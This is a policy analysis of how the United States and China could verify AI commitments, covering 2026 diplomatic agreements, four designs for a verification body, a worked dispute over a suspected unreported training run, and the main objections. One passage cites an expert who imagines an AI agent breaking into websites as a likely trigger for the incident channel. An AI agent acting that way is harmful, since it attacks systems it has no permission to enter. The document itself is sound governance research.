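The body should use the same form to report its findings on every developer. If the contents vary from report to report, a reader who sees nothing about refused access cannot tell whether inspectors saw everything or the developer asked them not to mention it. If the form has a line for refused access, readers will notice when it is blank. The body can also withhold details of a weakness while the developer fixes it, as the PCAOB does with its criticisms of audit firms, as long as the form shows that something has been withheld.

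An invented example shows how little confidential information a published finding needs to reveal. From January to March 2027, a verification body looked for training runs above 10^26 FLOP at a developer's five declared data centres. It gave a day's notice at four of them and chose which chips to examine. The developer refused access to the fifth, citing trade secrets, and the body did not search for undeclared sites. It found no such run at the four sites and could not reach a conclusion about the fifth. In practice inspections, its method had detected 85 per cent of runs of this size and raised a false alarm in 4 per cent of cases. At the developer's request, the body removed the sites' locations and the number of chips from the published report, which did not affect its conclusion. A government paid for the inspection, the developer could not change the text, and no inspector dissented.

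## How a two-country or many-country body could be built

No existing body could publish a finding like that about both American and Chinese developers. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, but they did not agree to let anyone inspect their companies. A verification body would need a much broader agreement, though it would probably have to grow out of the same talks.

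### What the United States and China have agreed

An earlier round of talks, held in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. China announced a new AI dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. The United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

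On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. They did not discuss export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The US and China held their first AI dialogue that month as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Linking AI to trade gives the talks senior backing, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

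After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments published separate but nearly identical accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it. This difference is harmless, but if the two governments defined a training run differently, they could disagree about whether a developer had failed to report one.

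Neither passage mentions inspections, training compute or test results. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear what would justify using the incident channel or what each side would tell the other.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for the channel. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. In the United States, only state laws require such reporting so far. Triolo also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

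On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would help each government understand the other's test results, but each would still have to take those results on trust.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when they would appear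 or how they would apply.

Bessent described a more specific agreement to CNBC that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a person taking part. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An inspector could not check the agreement as it stands, because no written text defines a major operation or how much a human has to do.

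China and the United States had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, described the round as upcoming. It is unclear whether the round took place on that date or produced any text.

### Four designs

A body that checked AI commitments across borders could take at least four forms, which differ mainly in how widely a company's secrets must be shared.

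| Design | Who holds the evidence | Who decides | What the public gets | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission of two governments | Each government, plus a shared record of visits | Both governments together | An agreed statement, or both positions | The two sides deadlock |
| Certification of national regulators | The national regulators | An international body judges regulators, and regulators judge companies | A list of certified countries | A regulator with good rules on paper protects its companies |
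| International inspectorate | The inspectorate's own staff | A council of governments | Summary findings | Secrets leak, or a powerful country refuses entry |
| Mutual recognition between institutes | The institute that did the testing | Each institute, for developers in its own country | Shared methods and short results | One institute is weak or lenient, and the other accepts its results |

#### A commission of two governments

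Like the ABM Treaty's commission, this design has a delegation from each government and no neutral official. A company's records go to its own government, which shows the other side only what is needed to settle a particular question. The design needs no new international organisation, so the two governments could probably set it up faster than an inspectorate.

A two-country body would leave out every other country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from MIRI, estimates that if the United States alone halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it would probably gain a couple of years. A less drastic limit would have the same weakness, although a reporting duty is such a small burden that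 companies would have less reason to move abroad.

#### Certification of national regulators

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. The body would check whether a regulator had the powers, staff and record to enforce agreed standards. It would not need to see a model's weights or a developer's compute total. Countries could restrict trade in chips and AI products with any country that failed certification.

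A certificate gives less information about a company than an inspection does. The certifying body could read a random sample of the regulator's case files with the secrets removed. If all 30 files in a sample were sound, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about a tenth of all the files were bad. It would still learn nothing about cases the regulator had never opened, such as an undeclared training run.

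The United States might also struggle to qualify because its federal regulators, unlike those of the EU and China, have no standing power to examine a developer's technology.

#### An international inspectorate

An inspectorate would employ its own technical staff, as the IAEA does, and send them into data centres. Scher and colleagues' draft takes this approach furthest because it is meant both to confirm reports and to stop the development of AI far more capable than people.

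The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's reporting threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban would have prohibited several existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside them. Nobody would be allowed to keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent utilisation, a hidden cluster of that size could break the approval rule by reaching 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, but it would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which runs would be banned.

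The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and others with significant power over AI might join later. The draft also supports the two countries' own efforts to verify compliance, so neither would have to rely on the inspectors alone.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. But much of the difficulty comes from the ban. Governments could instead give an inspectorate the much smaller job of confirming reports of runs above 10^26 FLOP, which would involve far fewer sites and require developers to give up much less.

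#### Mutual recognition between institutes

Under mutual recognition, each country's testing institute examines its own developers with agreed methods, and the other institute accepts the results. American and European drug regulators already rely on many of each other's factory inspections. For AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggests a less ambitious arrangement in which the United States and China would work on safety in parallel and share selected information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices would be a start.

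China doesn't yet have an obvious counterpart to the American and British institutes. Asia Society lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other state bodies with an interest in the subject, along with new technical networks, but finds that China lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risks. An American institute could not easily recognise Chinese results without knowing which body was responsible for them.

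Each institute could check the other by supplying some of the test questions. A Chinese institute might send an encrypted test to an American developer's secure enclave and receive only the answers, much as Singapore's institute tested Gemini. This would expose an institute that had exaggerated how safe its own country's models were. It would do little to verify compute reports, since a model's answers don't show how much computation its training used.

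#### Which to build first

Mutual recognition could start soonest because it requires sharing the fewest secrets. A commission is better suited to a dispute about compute. The two many-country designs face more political resistance. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that the United States and China disagree about the role of bodies such as the United Nations. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

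The designs can be combined. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge rather than a single arms control treaty. Expert bodies would handle technical evaluation, and senior officials would oversee the politics. For example, the two countries' experts could first compare tests while diplomats negotiated a right to ask about suspicious training runs.

### The Safe AI Forum's three approaches

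The governments have to decide what will count as proof, whichever design they choose. On 24 November the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes Chinese and Western researchers. The group divides verification into three approaches it considers complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

Most of the methods covered so far fit this scheme. Audits and interviews rely on oversight, zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics, and chip registers, network taps and neutral computers rely on infrastructure that someone has to build and guard. A commission would want evidence of all three kinds, because each side can dismiss the other's inspectors as biased but would find it harder to also dismiss a valid proof.

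Similar ideas have support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues for cryptographic proofs and replicable third-party tests.

Shih and colleagues caution that some of the mechanisms are more developed than others. Finding practical arrangements that both countries accept will take more research and testing, and the researchers will have to work with the authorities and industry. Shih and colleagues also want the two countries to develop verification methods in a way that both can trust, much as Britain and Norway tried to do with their warhead device.

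Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Neither government has announced an effort on that scale.

### A suspected unreported training run

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to tell each other about every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and have set up a commission to handle disputes. An American company has declared a data centre with 100,000 H100s, which it says it uses only to answer customers' questions. Chinese analysts conclude from satellite images of the cooling equipment that the site ran at nearly full power, day and night, for 90 days. Customer demand usually falls at night, so they suspect the company was training a model there. The case would work the same way with the countries reversed.

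1. Query. The Chinese delegation names the site, the dates and the threshold, and gives a general reason for its suspicion. It doesn't have to reveal its sources. The American government has ten days to reply.
2. Reply. The company tells its own government how many chip-hours it spent on each type of job. The American delegation passes on the totals but not the names of models or customers. China finds the reply unconvincing and asks for a visit.
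3. Managed access. Inspectors from both countries arrive with a day's notice. The company has covered its screens and put away documents. The inspectors choose racks at random, compare serial numbers with the register, and check whether the cables could support a large training run.
4. Rerun. The inspectors choose samples of the declared jobs, and a neutral computer repeats them. It shows only whether the results match.
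5. Private discussion. The delegations compare calculations and write drafts, which stay confidential.
6. Outcome. Within 60 days of the query, the commission publishes either an agreed statement or a recorded disagreement.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls the principle behind such a process "structured transparency". The parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and withhold model weights, training and customer data, test questions and unrelated infrastructure details.

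| Step | Chinese delegation | American delegation | Company | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Its own intelligence | The site, the dates and a general reason | The questions it has to answer | Nothing |
| Reply | Total chip-hours for each type of job | The totals and the company's supporting records | All its own records | Nothing |
| Managed access | Serial numbers, cables and uncovered equipment | The same | What the inspectors examine | Nothing |
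| Rerun | A match or a mismatch | A match or a mismatch | The records it loads into the machine | Nothing |
| Private discussion | Both sides' calculations and drafts | The same | Follow-up questions | Nothing |
| Outcome | The full record | The full record | The draft text, to check it for secrets | The agreed statement, or both positions |

#### How the two sides could disagree about the same facts

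The site had 216 million chip-hours available over the 90 days. If the reruns support the company's account of 150 million of them, the remaining 66 million may have been idle time, failed jobs or a hidden training run.

The American delegation assumes 40 per cent utilisation and calculates that 66 million chip-hours could provide 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is below the threshold, so it considers the matter closed. The Chinese delegation assumes 43 per cent, the highest figure Meta reported for Llama 3.1, and gets 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the threshold. Both assumptions are reasonable, so the delegations can disagree even though nobody has lied.

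This is partly because the company has to show that something did not happen. Harack and colleagues list the unequal burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of verification. China would need to find only one hidden run to prove its case, but the company has to account for almost everything its chips did.

The inspectors could settle the matter by sampling more jobs, if the company lets them. If these jobs account for 190 million chip-hours, the other 26 million could provide only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, even at 43 per cent utilisation. The commission could then publish a short statement that no training run above 10^26 FLOP took place at the site between the two dates, that the company granted all the access requested, and that the finding doesn't cover other sites. The statement would leave out the number of chips and how the company used them.

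If the company refuses, the commission records a disagreement. The public reads that China cannot rule out an unreported run, that the United States believes none took place, and that the company declined to provide more job records. Either government may explain its view but may not publish what its inspectors saw on the visit. China may still publish its satellite images, as the United States was free to publish its evidence about Krasnoyarsk.

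The United States could not run this process today. No federal agency has a routine power to search a private data centre, let alone bring Chinese officials along, so a company could decline the visit. Congress would probably have to pass a law first.

### The main objections

#### Inspectors as spies

Governments have abandoned agreements over concerns about inspection before. The 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive verification, according to the online journal War on the Rocks. A government might likewise suspect that a foreign inspector in a data centre was there to learn how its companies train models.

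According to War on the Rocks, large data centres and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could require their owners to produce logs. Better chips might eventually provide proof of how their owners had used them without revealing the training process. The commission could bar its inspectors from working for any AI developer for several years.

These measures would probably be enough for a commercial site whose inspectors only count chips and check cables. They would be less convincing at a site that also does military work, where even the layout may be secret. A government would want to exempt such sites, but an exempt site with enough chips could hide a run that the agreement was supposed to reveal. Counting chips as they enter a military site and limiting how many it can hold might be an acceptable compromise.

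#### Accusations of model copying

American developers have accused Chinese ones of training models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Inspectors who read training data might find evidence of it. A developer that had distilled a rival's model would therefore have a reason to resist inspection even if it had obeyed every compute limit, and a developer that hadn't distilled one might fear a false accusation.

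The two governments could keep the training data inside the neutral computer, so that inspectors see only whether a rerun matches. This would be safer than agreeing that nobody may use the commission's evidence in a lawsuit or to justify sanctions. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because an official can't forget what an inspector has reported.

Inspections that reveal a compute total would add little to a rival's ability to copy a public model, which it can already do through ordinary customer access. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most or all frontier companies in both countries probably understand general technical metrics well, so sharing them is unlikely to change the balance between the countries. This seems right for compute totals, but not for a new training method.

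#### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, partly to slow Chinese AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China objected, and critics quoted by ChinaFile expect Beijing to use AI talks mainly to complain about such controls.

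The objection is more serious for compute reports than for tests, because a complete register would show which chips had reached China in breach of American rules. China would have good reason to leave them out, which would undermine the inspections.

Hash commitments could reduce the problem. China could hand over one for each chip, made from the chip's serial number and a secret random number so that nobody could guess the serial number from the hash. It would reveal those two numbers only when inspectors picked that chip. The United States would learn about the few hundred chips in the sample but not the whole stock. The United States might also have to promise not to punish anyone for chips found this way, which Congress would probably dislike.

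Chips rented abroad are harder to cover. If a Chinese company trains a model in a third country, neither member of a two-country commission can let inspectors in. The host country would have to join or at least consent.

#### Governments that protect their own companies

A government that regards its leading AI company as a national asset has reason to give that company the benefit of the doubt. If China's leaders want to protect a company, the country's regulators cannot easily defy them. The American record isn't reassuring either, because the White House kept its own framework for model reviews secret.

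The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that self-reporting does not replace external verification, and a report that a friendly government merely passes on is not much better. This objection applies most to certification and mutual recognition, because foreigners never see the original evidence. In a commission or an inspectorate, someone from outside can choose which site to visit. Employees could also have a protected way to contact the other delegation, although their own government might well treat this as espionage.

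#### Deadlock

Either member of a two-country commission can prevent it from reaching an agreed finding. An inspectorate could have the same problem. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council starts with the same two members, and neither would readily accept a rule that let the other overrule it.

VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship can support. He still sees value in dialogue as a way to build confidence.

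A fixed deadline for publication would at least prevent a government from using deadlock to keep a dispute secret. But the deadline shouldn't be too short, since publicity can make governments less willing to compromise, as it did over Krasnoyarsk. The commission could also ask a few technical experts from other countries for a non-binding opinion. For the 66 million chip-hours, they might say which utilisation figure was more realistic for that site.

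#### The speed of AI development

Asia Society thinks the talks will take at least one or two years to produce an arrangement. The rules could be out of date before the first inspection. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with a given amount of compute become more capable as algorithms and data improve. A compute threshold that catches every dangerous model today may therefore miss some in two years.

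The governments could review the threshold every six months and let technical staff propose the new figure. They could also begin with duties that need little equipment, such as giving notice of large training runs, and build the neutral computers while diplomats negotiate inspections. The pace of AI development is therefore a strong argument against waiting for a complete inspectorate, but a weaker one against setting up a small commission.

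Even a small commission could be too slow if it acted only after a training run had ended. In the example above, it takes up to 60 days to reach a finding about a run that may have lasted 90, and the developer could be using the model by then. If governments had to notify each other of runs in advance, as developers must notify the EU, inspectors could take their first readings during training.
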